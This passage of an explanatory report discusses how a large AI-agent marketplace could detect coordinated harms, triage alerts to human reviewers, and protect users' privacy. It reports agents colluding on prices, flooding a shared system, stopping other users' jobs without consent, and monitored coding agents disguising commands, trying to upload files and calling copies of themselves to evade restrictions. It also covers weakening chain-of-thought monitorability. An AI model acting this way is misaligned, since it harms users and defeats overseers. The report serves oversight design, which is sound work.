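The calculation assumes that the logs lose records independently. If one fault deletes a payment from both, the estimate will be too low. When the researchers used only two telemetry logs, their interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. They also needed a record of the end state, meaning what had changed by the time the agents finished. Account balances provide such a record for payments, but a search or a private message between agents may leave no lasting change to check against.

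## Finding harmful patterns that no single record shows

A harm can go unnoticed in a complete log if every record looks acceptable on its own. To find a price cartel, or the hotel owner with 500 review accounts, the marketplace has to compare records from many agents and check whether they are more alike than they would be by chance. This is harder with agents than with people, because agents built on the same model tend to act alike without any contact with each other.

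### Harms that exist only in a group

| Harm | Measurable sign | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion on prices | Prices stay well above cost and move together | Price histories of all sellers, their costs, messages between their agents |
| Flood of identical actions | Far more actions per minute than usual for that hour and task | Times, content hashes, the account and deployer behind each action |
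| Instruction or error that spreads | The number of agents repeating it grows steadily, and most had contact with an earlier case | Content, and which agent read what and when |
| Failure of a shared model | Many agents make the same mistake without any contact | The model and version behind each agent |

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that produced some of these harms. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, so a search of their messages would have found no agreement. Equal prices don't prove collusion, since competition also pushes sellers towards one price. But competition pushes that price down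 towards cost, so the marketplace needs some information about costs to distinguish the two.

In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

A spreading instruction and a fault in a shared model can produce the same daily total, but their timing differs. If ten agents repeat a bad instruction and the number doubles every hour, the instruction takes about 17 hours to reach all of the marketplace's million agents. A model fault can appear in all the affected agents at once. Records of what each agent read help tell the two apart, though agents partly choose what they read. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, observes that the agents that found the message board in the Hugging Face attack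 were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

### From a graph to a case

Analysts usually begin with a graph in which each agent is a point and each interaction is an arrow from one agent to another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) maps Moltbook, the social network for agents, by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent it had replied to. The graph had 5,981 agents and 70,145 arrows, less than 0.2% of the number possible. Its reciprocity, the share of arrows with a matching arrow in the other direction, was about 20%. On the marketplace, arrows could also stand for payments and for the use of a shared account or file. Clusters with unusually many arrows are worth a closer look. If the marketplace works from a sample, it should sample whole conversations or neighbourhoods.

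The next step is to set a baseline of normal activity for each hour and type of task. The baseline has to account for changes to the platform itself. Agents typically join Moltbook by installing an add-on that fetches a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared 1.3 million posts with archived versions of the instructions and found that new hard limits, such as caps on posting, changed agents' behaviour immediately. Daily posts halved after a redesign of the list in March. A detector using February's baseline might have flagged the drop as a coordinated withdrawal.

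With a baseline, the marketplace can measure how far a group departs from it.

- Synchrony is the number of agents that do the same thing within a short period, compared with the usual number.
- Similarity can be measured with hashes for exact copies. For other messages, Holtz used the Jaccard index, the number of different words two messages share divided by the number that appear in either. Exact copies made up 34.1% of Moltbook messages, but the average index among the rest was only 0.041, so agents were mostly copying templates word for word instead of rephrasing them.
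- Concentration shows whether a few agents account for most of the activity. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all agents do equally much, to 1, when one agent does everything. For activity on Moltbook, it was 0.839.
- Speed of spread is the number of agents that take up a behaviour in each hour, relative to the number already doing it.

To test whether a pattern could be due to chance, software can shuffle event times within the same hour and task type, keeping each agent's number of events fixed. It repeats this 1,000 times and counts how many shuffled versions look as synchronised as the real one. If none do, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a marketplace that checks 10,000 patterns every ten minutes runs 1.44 million tests a day, so a threshold of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,440 false alarms a day. The marketplace needs a much stricter threshold. People still have to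 read the cases that pass it, because the test can show that agents did not act independently but not why.

### Sixty similar reviews

Suppose 600 agents each post one hotel review on the marketplace within ten minutes, and 60 of the reviews use almost the same wording. Over the past month, 2% of reviews at that hour used this wording. Independent agents would therefore produce about

600 × 0.02 = 12 such reviews,

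with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.4. Sixty is 14 standard deviations above the expected number, far too many for chance, even allowing for the thousands of other wordings the marketplace checks.

A shared model could still explain it. Say agents on one model use this wording in 15% of their reviews, and other agents use it in 0.5%. That model normally writes a tenth of all reviews, which gives the usual 2%. This morning, however, its deployer introduced a feature that posts a review after every stay, and the model wrote 400 of the 600. The expected number is now

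400 × 0.15 + 200 × 0.005 = 61.

Agents that had no contact with each other would have produced the same burst. The marketplace could determine this only if deployers disclosed which model each agent uses.

The model's habits may not explain which hotels the reviews are about. If one hotel normally gets 1% of reviews, fewer than one of the 60 should be about it. If 45 of them praise that hotel, the model's habits don't explain it, and a reviewer would then read the cases. The hotel's owner might control the accounts, or somebody might have planted an instruction in the hotel's listing. The hotel might also have asked a large party of guests for reviews as they checked out.

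### Similar behaviour without coordination

Real agents can be even more alike than those in the example. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. A detector that treated a shared name as evidence of contact would have reported 153 suspicious pairs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they have different histories and run on different models, but still to be more alike than people would be in the same situation.

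Such similarity can do damage without any collusion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two shared resources. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to resource A and at least two to resource B. Putting a different number in each agent's prompt barely changed the total number of requests for A, which was 158 of 216 with the numbers and 160 without them. But choices within groups became more varied, and more groups completed every job (nine of 24). Platform-wide totals alone would not have shown this improvement, so the marketplace should also measure how much choices vary within each group.

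### What outsiders measured on Moltbook

Moltbook launched in late January 2026, and researchers could download most of what its agents posted. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts from the first few days. They had an AI model sort the posts by topic and by five levels of toxicity. The model had matched 92% of human labels on a random sample of 381 posts. About a third of the posts were greetings and other socialising. The model rated about 93% of posts about technology as safe, compared with 40% of those about politics, so a single toxicity baseline for the whole site would suit neither topic.

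10a Labs studied 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February for *When Agents Talk* (2026), which the essay *No Agent's Land* reproduces with a commentary. It classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The same three categories add up to 18.6% in the data of Jiang and colleagues, but the agreement is partly a coincidence:

| Category | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% |
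| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Hostility is evidently hard to distinguish from manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category may be too broad. The malicious share is more reliable because a security expert also reviewed the posts that 10a Labs' classifier had labeled malicious.

A single operator also affected both totals. On 31 January, two accounts that 10a Labs believes one person controlled published 4,999 posts in one minute, while the rest of the site averaged roughly 20 a minute that day. Without the 7,179 posts from the two accounts' spam campaigns, the harmful share in 10a Labs' data would fall from 18.3% to about 15.6%. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 near-identical posts from one agent, probably part of the same flood. If their labelling model counted all of these as harmful, removing them would halve the harmful share in their data,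 to 9.3%. That share peaked at 67% in the hour of the flood. They attribute the peak partly to crowd dynamics, but one operator could account for most of it.

Floods of posts from two accounts are easy to find. 10a Labs also found 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links. Each came from a different account, so the pattern would show up only if the links were compared across posts.

Studies of replies on Moltbook found little real conversation. Holtz reported that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that the typical first comment arrived 24 seconds after the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a reciprocity of 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues also found low reciprocity, along with a few dominant hubs, across 122,438 posts. Instant comments from accounts that never return would suggest bots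 on a human network, but they are normal on Moltbook, where a small group whose members keep answering one another would stand out more.

Other measurements look much the same for people and agents, so they are of little use for telling the two apart. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found that, as on human sites, a small minority produced much of the activity and attention to posts faded over time.

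### How many agents, and how autonomous

Published counts of Moltbook's agents range from about 6,000 to 2.9 million, mainly because they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 6,159 | Agents that had posted or commented |
| Early February | 17,000 | Human owners |
| 5 February | 1.6 million | Registered accounts |
| 12 February | 2.6 million | Registered accounts |
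| 13 February | 39,500 | Accounts that had posted |
| 9 March | 120,811 | Accounts that had posted |
| 14 April | 175,886 | Accounts that had posted |
| 6 June | 206,839 | Accounts verified by a human owner |
| 6 June | 2.9 million | Registered accounts |
| October | About 185,000 | Active accounts in the study by De Marzo and colleagues |

Registering an account took almost no effort at first. Neowin reports that one researcher's agent registered 500,000 accounts on its own. The security company Wiz found the 17,000 owners in an exposed database, according to Fortune (2026), which works out at about 94 registered accounts per owner. The counts of active accounts are cumulative, so they rise steadily and don't show how many agents were running on a given day.

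The public data are also incomplete. The 14 April figure comes from a public archive built by repeatedly querying Moltbook. The archive holds 2.6 million posts but only 1.2 million comments, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments in about half the time. A reply graph built from the archive would therefore be missing most of the replies.

Most importantly, outsiders could not establish whether an account was acting autonomously. People write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, and they can also post through an agent's account with a simple program. Since February, Moltbook has required agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but a person can have an AI model solve it. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Until Moltbook fixed a fault, Nagli could also edit any existing post,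 so the text of early posts may have been altered.

10a Labs argues that whether a person or an agent wrote a post matters little for security, since a malicious instruction is dangerous whoever posts it. That is true of the danger to agents that read the post. But authorship matters for judging whether agents themselves tend to collude or turn hostile, because a person could have written the same posts as a joke. Public posts also don't show which agents read an instruction or acted on it, and 10a Labs did not try to measure whether any did.

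Meta bought Moltbook in March and was still running it in late 2026. A Meta executive quoted by The Decoder described the site as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". By June, owners had verified about 7% of registered accounts. Meta can use verification to find out whom to contact about an agent, but not who wrote its posts.

### When each person has a separate agent

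Moltbook's data don't measure how well agents served their owners. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this in 77 simulated scenarios where several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a coordinator, one agent that served everyone, with teams that had a separate agent for each user.

Teams did worse than a coordinator in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. Teams that could not message each other achieved 7%. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An inactive agent produces almost no records, so a monitor that looks for suspicious acts would miss this problem.

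Total output can also mislead. Agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs, so a platform that tracked only the group's results would count the interfering runs as successes. The platform also needs to record whose job an agent stopped or cut back and whether the owner agreed.

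In a setting where personal assistants placed group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Among team runs that ended in an order, the request was sent to the ordering agent in 94–99%, but it entered that agent's context before the order in only 47–67%. A log of sent messages would make the agent appear to have ignored the user, when often it had not yet seen the request. The marketplace should therefore record when agents receive messages as well as when they send them. It could also block an order until the agent has read its pending messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with such a block, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% without it.

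These scenarios deliberately created competition for resources, and an AI model judged whether agents had consented, with no check against human judgement. The coordinator is also an unrealistic standard for an open marketplace, because no single agent there sees every user's request. Still, the software scored the outcomes from logs, and the gap appeared in every setting. More communication did not always help, and in the clinic Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still share notes on patients.

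### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. It then proposes versions of these measures for AI agents.

Monitoring is the easiest to transfer to the marketplace. Electricity regulators look for prices that become unusually similar and for suppliers that withhold capacity together, while procurement authorities look for bidders who take turns winning. Some of these tests work even when only part of a group colludes. The marketplace could run these tests on its own price records and use the results to decide which sellers to investigate.

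Market design can remove the information that colluders rely on. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price intentions, because the announcements let them signal increases to one another. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game used a public listings board in a similar way. Buyers need to see current prices, but the marketplace could hide information they don't need, such as sellers' planned price changes.

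Leniency for cartel members who confess is harder to apply to agents. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding the first agent that reports collusion, but how an agent responds depends on its training, which the marketplace doesn't control. Offering leniency to the deployers seems more workable, because they have money and reputations to lose.

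Sanctions against agents have a similar weakness. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusion nearly disappeared when the designers penalised learning agents for pricing above the market average. That penalty was part of the agents' learning process, but a marketplace can usually only restrict or ban an agent. The agent's operator can then return with a slightly altered copy, so a ban has to apply to the deployer or principal responsible.

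Collusion is also difficult to distinguish from useful cooperation. Agents that agree on a minimum price harm buyers, but they would show the same synchrony and similarity as agents that agree to take turns with an overloaded queue, which helps everyone. The marketplace therefore needs to publish rules on what agents may coordinate, and its reviewers need to see enough of the content to tell what a group agreed on.

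## Turning alerts into human decisions

A detector's alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. The marketplace needs a fixed procedure for getting each alert to a person who can stop an agent, with a time limit on each step.

### From a rule to a person

Most of the process has to be automatic. Fixed rules and a lightweight classifier check every event, a stronger AI model reads the whole trace behind each alert, and people see only the cases it passes on. The suggested time limits below are for the most severe alerts and add up to about an hour, roughly the time responders had to act in the Hugging Face attack.

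| Step | What it examines | What it passes on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One event, against limits such as a spending cap | The event, blocked or held, and the rule it broke | Under a second |
| Cheap classifier | One event and the few before it | A risk score and the trace identifier | 1 minute |
| Stronger model | The whole trace and any related alerts | A case file | 9 minutes |
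| Human reviewer | The case file and the records behind it | A dismissal, a limit on the agent, or a request to pause more widely | 20 minutes |
| Person with authority to pause | The request, and what a pause would cost | An order covering an agent, a deployer or a feature | 30 minutes |

The case file matters most because the reviewer has little time to look for anything else. It should show how many agents are involved, what they have told each other, and which permissions they had. Each statement should link to the original record so the reviewer can check the model's account.

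If nobody answers a severe alert in time, the marketplace should pause the agent automatically, as OpenAI plans to do with its own tests. For less severe alerts, this default would do more harm than good because it would interrupt many honest customers' purchases.

The person who orders a pause also has to decide when it ends. The AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this in 2026, after agents in one of its hacking evaluations took sustained action against real people that was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the Institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. It reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most evaluations by 1 October.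 A marketplace has a stronger reason than AISI to state the conditions for restarting at the outset, because AISI was pausing its own work, while a marketplace that pauses a deployer cuts off that deployer's customers.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose one event in 100,000 on the marketplace is seriously harmful, or 2,000 a day. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it produces

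2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800 true alerts, and

199,998,000 × 0.001 ≈ 200,000 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take about 16,800 hours, or the daily work of 2,100 full-time reviewers.

A stricter threshold that lowered the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of reviewers needed to about 230. But stricter thresholds usually miss more harm. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the classifier would miss another 600 harmful events every day.

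Grouping alerts by trace avoids that loss. Many alerts concern the same task, and if a trace has four on average, reviewers would have 50,450 cases instead of 201,800 alerts. If a case takes ten minutes to read and a single alert takes five, grouping halves the work. The proportion of cases that are real would match the proportion of alerts that are real, provided real and false alerts cluster to the same extent.

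The stronger model makes a much larger difference. The table assumes that it passes on 90% of real cases and 2% of false ones. The last row also assumes that there are five remaining cases per operator and that reviewing each operator takes half an hour.

| What people review | Items a day | Share that are real | Minutes each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 201,800 | 0.9% | 5 | 2,100 |
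| Alerts grouped by trace | 50,450 | 0.9% | 10 | 1,050 |
| Single alerts passed on by the stronger model | 5,620 | 29% | 5 | 59 |
| Traces passed on by the stronger model | 1,405 | 29% | 10 | 29 |
| The same traces, grouped by operator | 281 | 29% | 30 | 18 |

The stronger model is affordable because it reads only the traces with alerts. The marketplace produces 4 TB of content a day, which is about a trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Reading all of it would cost $2 million a day at an assumed $2 per million tokens. Reading the 50,450 traces with alerts would cost about $10,000, assuming 20 events and 100,000 tokens per trace.

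The second stage also misses some of the harmful events that the first stage caught. Together the two stages catch 81% of harmful events (0.9 × 0.9), so up to 380 a day never reach a person.

The 2% figure is the most doubtful assumption. The stronger model judges only events that the classifier has already flagged, so the harmless events it sees are the ones that look most like harm. If the two systems learned from similar data, they may also make the same mistakes. If the stronger model passed on 20% of false cases, the marketplace would need about 217 reviewers instead of 29.

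Alerts also arrive unevenly. If 29 reviewers cover 24 hours in shifts, about ten are on duty at a time. A flood of spam that produced 600 extra cases in a few minutes would take those ten reviewers ten hours to clear. Grouping cases by operator helps most during such floods, because one decision can settle hundreds of cases. It helps less when someone spreads agents over accounts that the marketplace cannot connect.

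### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has run a similar chain on the coding agents its employees use. In March 2026 the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and read everything each agent had seen, written and done, including its reasoning. The more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were provoking the agents as a test. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The behavior the system detected included agents disguising commands, trying to upload files to the public internet,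 and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

The volume of alerts was manageable, at about seven a day and fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. At 20 events per trace, the marketplace has 10 million traces a day, so the same rate would produce up to 1,000 cases a day, not far from the 1,405 in the table. But the marketplace would have a harder job than OpenAI, which could read its agents' reasoning and set the rules for all of them.

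According to OpenAI, the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they notice. The monitor's limited coverage was a larger problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test run, outside the monitor's main use.

The checks also came after the agents had acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions beforehand. On the marketplace, a 30-minute delay is acceptable for review fraud that develops slowly, but it is too long for a payment that clears in seconds, unless a fixed rule has already held the payment.

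By late October the chain had more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal state as it works. The marketplace couldn't use them because it doesn't run the agents' models. It would have to ask the models' operators to run the probes and pass on the alerts.

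### Why AI reviewers may become less reliable

Using one AI model to check another is now common, but the AI Security Institute cautions in its December primer that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. The Institute warned in May that some of these techniques could degrade, and it has since tracked the properties they depend on while testing new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

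OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, describes their study of two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing down any reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to read, and how far it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

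This would affect deployers most, because they have access to the agents' reasoning. The marketplace relies mainly on actions and messages, so it would lose less evidence, but it also has less to begin with.

A decline in the stronger model's performance would be easy to miss. If it went from forwarding 90% of real cases to forwarding 60%, the reviewers' daily queue would shrink from 1,405 cases to 1,270. That would look like a slightly quieter day, but the model would be dismissing 135 more real cases each day without any person seeing them. To notice this, people have to read some of the cases the model dismissed.

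### The case that people cannot keep up

Even a manageable queue is useful only if reviewers read it carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely. They tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and are more likely to agree with one they see before forming their own view.

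Over time, people who leave a task to a machine lose the skill to judge how well it was done. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operators of very capable systems are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also make the agents worse. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so careless approvals may reinforce the behaviour that people failed to question.

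Much of their evidence comes from people supervising tools that work for them, such as programmers with coding agents. Staying attentive could be harder for the marketplace's staff. A reviewer of the unfiltered alerts would read 96 a day and find less than one real case on average, so someone who dismissed them all unread would be right more than 99% of the time. After the stronger model has filtered the traces, a reviewer reads 48 a day and about 14 are real. Reviewers then have a reason to read carefully, and a supervisor can soon spot someone who doesn't.

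The filter creates a new risk that reviewers will simply adopt the model's conclusion. The marketplace could hide that conclusion until the reviewer has looked at the evidence and recorded a view. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such deliberate friction at important points. They also recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating staff, and preserving their skills. The marketplace could help preserve those skills by having each reviewer regularly investigate a case from the raw records, without AI help.

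Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, thinks human oversight works for "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. A marketplace with a million agents would therefore need at least 100,000 overseers. He quotes a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom's work and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing shared resources. The DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor each other, though they admit that nobody has worked out how. Davenport wants humans to do the monitoring, and concludes that the number of agents must fall.

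The figure of ten is Davenport's judgement, and he offers no measurements to support it. A ban suits cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where a single company ran all the agents involved. It suits the marketplace less well, because most agents there could belong to people who run only one or two. A limit of ten per operator might therefore hardly reduce the total. The household agents that all switched energy supplier within minutes would have complied with such a limit. The limit would also be hard to enforce while operators can hide behind many accounts.

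A weaker measure seems more promising. The marketplace could require anyone who wants to run more than, say, 100 agents to explain in advance who will supervise them and how that person can stop them all.

### Overseeing rules and samples instead of single acts

One reply to Davenport is that oversight doesn't require following a million agents, which nobody can do. Bariach (2026) argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that as agents begin to work together, safety will depend on the world they share, and that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough. People can govern much of that shared world through decisions that each cover many acts.

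For example, a manager might approve a rule that holds any payment above £500 from an account less than a day old. The manager can spend a week on this one decision, which then applies to every such payment. Setting the classifier's threshold is a similar decision. The stricter setting described earlier would save the work of nearly 1,900 reviewers but miss 600 more harms a day. A named person who has seen both figures should make that choice.

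Reviewers can check whether the rules and models still work by reading a sample of dismissed cases. At 90% sensitivity, the stronger model dismisses about 49,000 cases a day, of which 45 are real. Suppose four full-time reviewers together read 1,000 randomly chosen dismissed cases each week. Over four weeks, they would expect to find about four real ones. If the model's sensitivity had fallen to 60%, they would expect about 15. They would probably detect the decline within a month while reading only a small fraction of the dismissed cases.

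Oversight through rules and samples has serious gaps. Rules work best against harms that somebody has anticipated, and a sample is unlikely to include a rare attack. A weekly sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss a single hijacked agent among 10 million daily traces. Mistakes also spread further, since a badly written rule affects every customer it covers. The marketplace still needs people to investigate individual cases, especially severe or unfamiliar ones.

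### What developers do in practice

Direct evidence on how people oversee agents is scarce. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. To oversee agents, the developers set up controls before giving an agent a task, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result.

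The first two support the reply to Davenport, because these developers did part of their oversight before the agent acted. Their reviews support the objection, because developers found code written by agents difficult to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the result as efficient rather than perfect oversight. The marketplace's reviewers could easily take the same shortcut by treating the stronger model's approval as proof that a trace is harmless.

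The study is small, and 12 of the participants worked for the same company as the researchers. It also isn't independent support for the argument by Mitchell and colleagues, because one of them co-wrote the study they cite. The participants were heavy users with technical skills who supervised their own agents. Platform staff who review strangers' agents have less context, so they may well rely on shortcuts even more than the participants did.

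### What would count as meaningful oversight

A useful definition of meaningful oversight is that people can change what agents do, in time to matter, using evidence they can check for themselves. A person who clicks "approve" 500 times a day is in the loop but may have no influence on what happens. On the marketplace, this definition leads to measurable conditions.

| Condition | What to look for |
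|---|---|
| Time | Severe cases reach a person who can order a pause within an hour |
| Evidence | Reviewers can open the original records, and often do |
| Attention | Workloads allow about ten minutes a case, including on busy days |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers sometimes overrule the model, and a second reader often agrees with them |
| Power | A pause order stops the agent and its sub-agents, and staff have tested this |
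| Coverage | People regularly read random samples of dismissed cases and of activity that nothing flagged |

No single number is enough to judge human review. If a reviewer never overrules the model, the reviewer may be inattentive or the model may be right, and only a second review of the same cases can show which. OpenAI's response to the June alert met the condition on power because staff could have stopped the test, but they didn't know enough about the message board to see why they should.

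No reviewer can act in time to stop a harm that is over in seconds. People oversee fast payments by choosing the rule that holds or releases them, checking samples of the results, and changing the rule when it fails.

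## Protecting the people behind the agents

Reviewers need an agent's original records to judge its conduct, but those records also describe the agent's user. Chan and colleagues warned that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent could amount to information about its user. This information may also be easier to collect, because a single deployer handles everything the agent does, whereas people who do the same tasks themselves leave records with many companies.

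An agent's log can reveal more about a person than their browsing history can. Flanagan points out that the log may show what someone was trying to achieve, within what limits, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Her examples include people who use agents because of a disability, to find affordable housing, or to work out whether they can retire.

Several parties could misuse the log of the woman in Leeds. Her agent's deployer could use it to target advertising. A hotel marketplace that learned her spending limit could show her rooms priced just below it. A government could search the logs to find everyone who bought a particular medicine or travelled to a protest. A thief who stole the log would know when her house was empty.

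### How scattered records identify a person

Suppose a person's agent uses the same label, A17, on every site. The sites never learn the person's name, and they share only basic facts about each transaction.

| Site | Record under A17 |
|---|---|
| Airline | One seat from Leeds to Lisbon on 11 December, returning on 14 December |
| Pharmacy | The same medicine every 28 days, sent to a parcel locker in Headingley |
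| Job board | An interview on 15 December |

A colleague knows that she lives in Headingley and is spending that weekend in Lisbon. If 60 of the passengers return on the 14th and one in 60 uses that locker, only about one person fits both details. By combining the records, the colleague learns which medicine she takes and that she is looking for another job, which is much more than any one record would have revealed.

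In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified subscribers in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names, by comparing the ratings with reviews on a public website.

### Collecting less, deleting sooner and changing labels

The simplest protection is not to record a fact. When the marketplace checks a payment against the £250 limit, it could store "within limit" and discard the £250 figure. But if the check later turned out to be faulty, nobody could repeat it.

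Short retention limits how much a thief can steal at once, but investigators lose the evidence of harms that come to light late, as on DseWiki. Deleting only the content of events isn't enough to protect people. The colleague needed only the kind of basic fields that the example marketplace keeps for a year, not messages or page text. The marketplace could replace customer codes in older records with new random ones, but then it couldn't link the events of a slow fraud across several months.

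Labels that change between platforms would have stopped the colleague. The deployer's software can create them by hashing the customer's number with the platform's name and a secret key. The airline then sees the customer as A17, and the pharmacy sees the same customer as K92. But a scammer active on ten platforms also looks like ten customers to everyone except the deployer.

Exact times can undo this protection. If a payment company and the marketplace both record a £230 payment at 14:02:11, anyone with both sets of records can probably match them. Rounding times to the hour would prevent this, but an investigator matching records by time would then have to sort through about 8 million candidate events instead of a few thousand.

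### Anonymous credentials

With an anonymous credential, an agent can prove that it belongs to an approved customer, or that it has stayed within a limit, without revealing who that customer is. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, are one way to build such a credential. A marketplace could use them to limit each customer to 20 posts a day.

1. An issuer, such as the deployer, checks the customer's identity once.
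2. Each day the agent's software picks 20 random numbers and disguises each one with a secret factor.
3. The issuer signs the disguised numbers, which it cannot read.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on each original number.
5. The agent hands over one signed number with each post. The marketplace checks the signature and refuses any number it has seen before.

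The mathematics of step 4 is short. In the RSA signature system, the issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power *d*, and anyone can check the result with a public power *e*, which reverses *d*. The software disguises *m* as *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer returns

(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*,

and the software divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, the signature on *m*. (All of this uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) The issuer never saw *m*, so it cannot recognise the number even if the marketplace later shows it.

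This protects honest and dishonest customers equally. The hotel owner who wanted 500 false reviews would need 25 days, or 25 people willing to lend their credentials. But the marketplace could not connect the reviews to each other or ban the owner, and a court order would not help because nobody would have a record of the link. Anonymous credentials therefore suit searches and page views, where the main danger is excessive volume, but are a poor choice for payments, where a victim of fraud needs to find the person responsible.

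### Clio and the study of groups

Much oversight concerns groups, so an analyst may not need to see any individual's records. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which analyses conversations with an AI model (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
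3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A stronger model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A final check by a model removes any description that still contains private information.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy on harmful topics was 84%. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information.

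Clio is also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The example marketplace's traces are about 100 times as long, so running it on 100,000 of them would cost around $2,500 at the same prices.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but by looking at them together Anthropic found a network of automated accounts and removed it. For this kind of work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check that apply when researchers study general use, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

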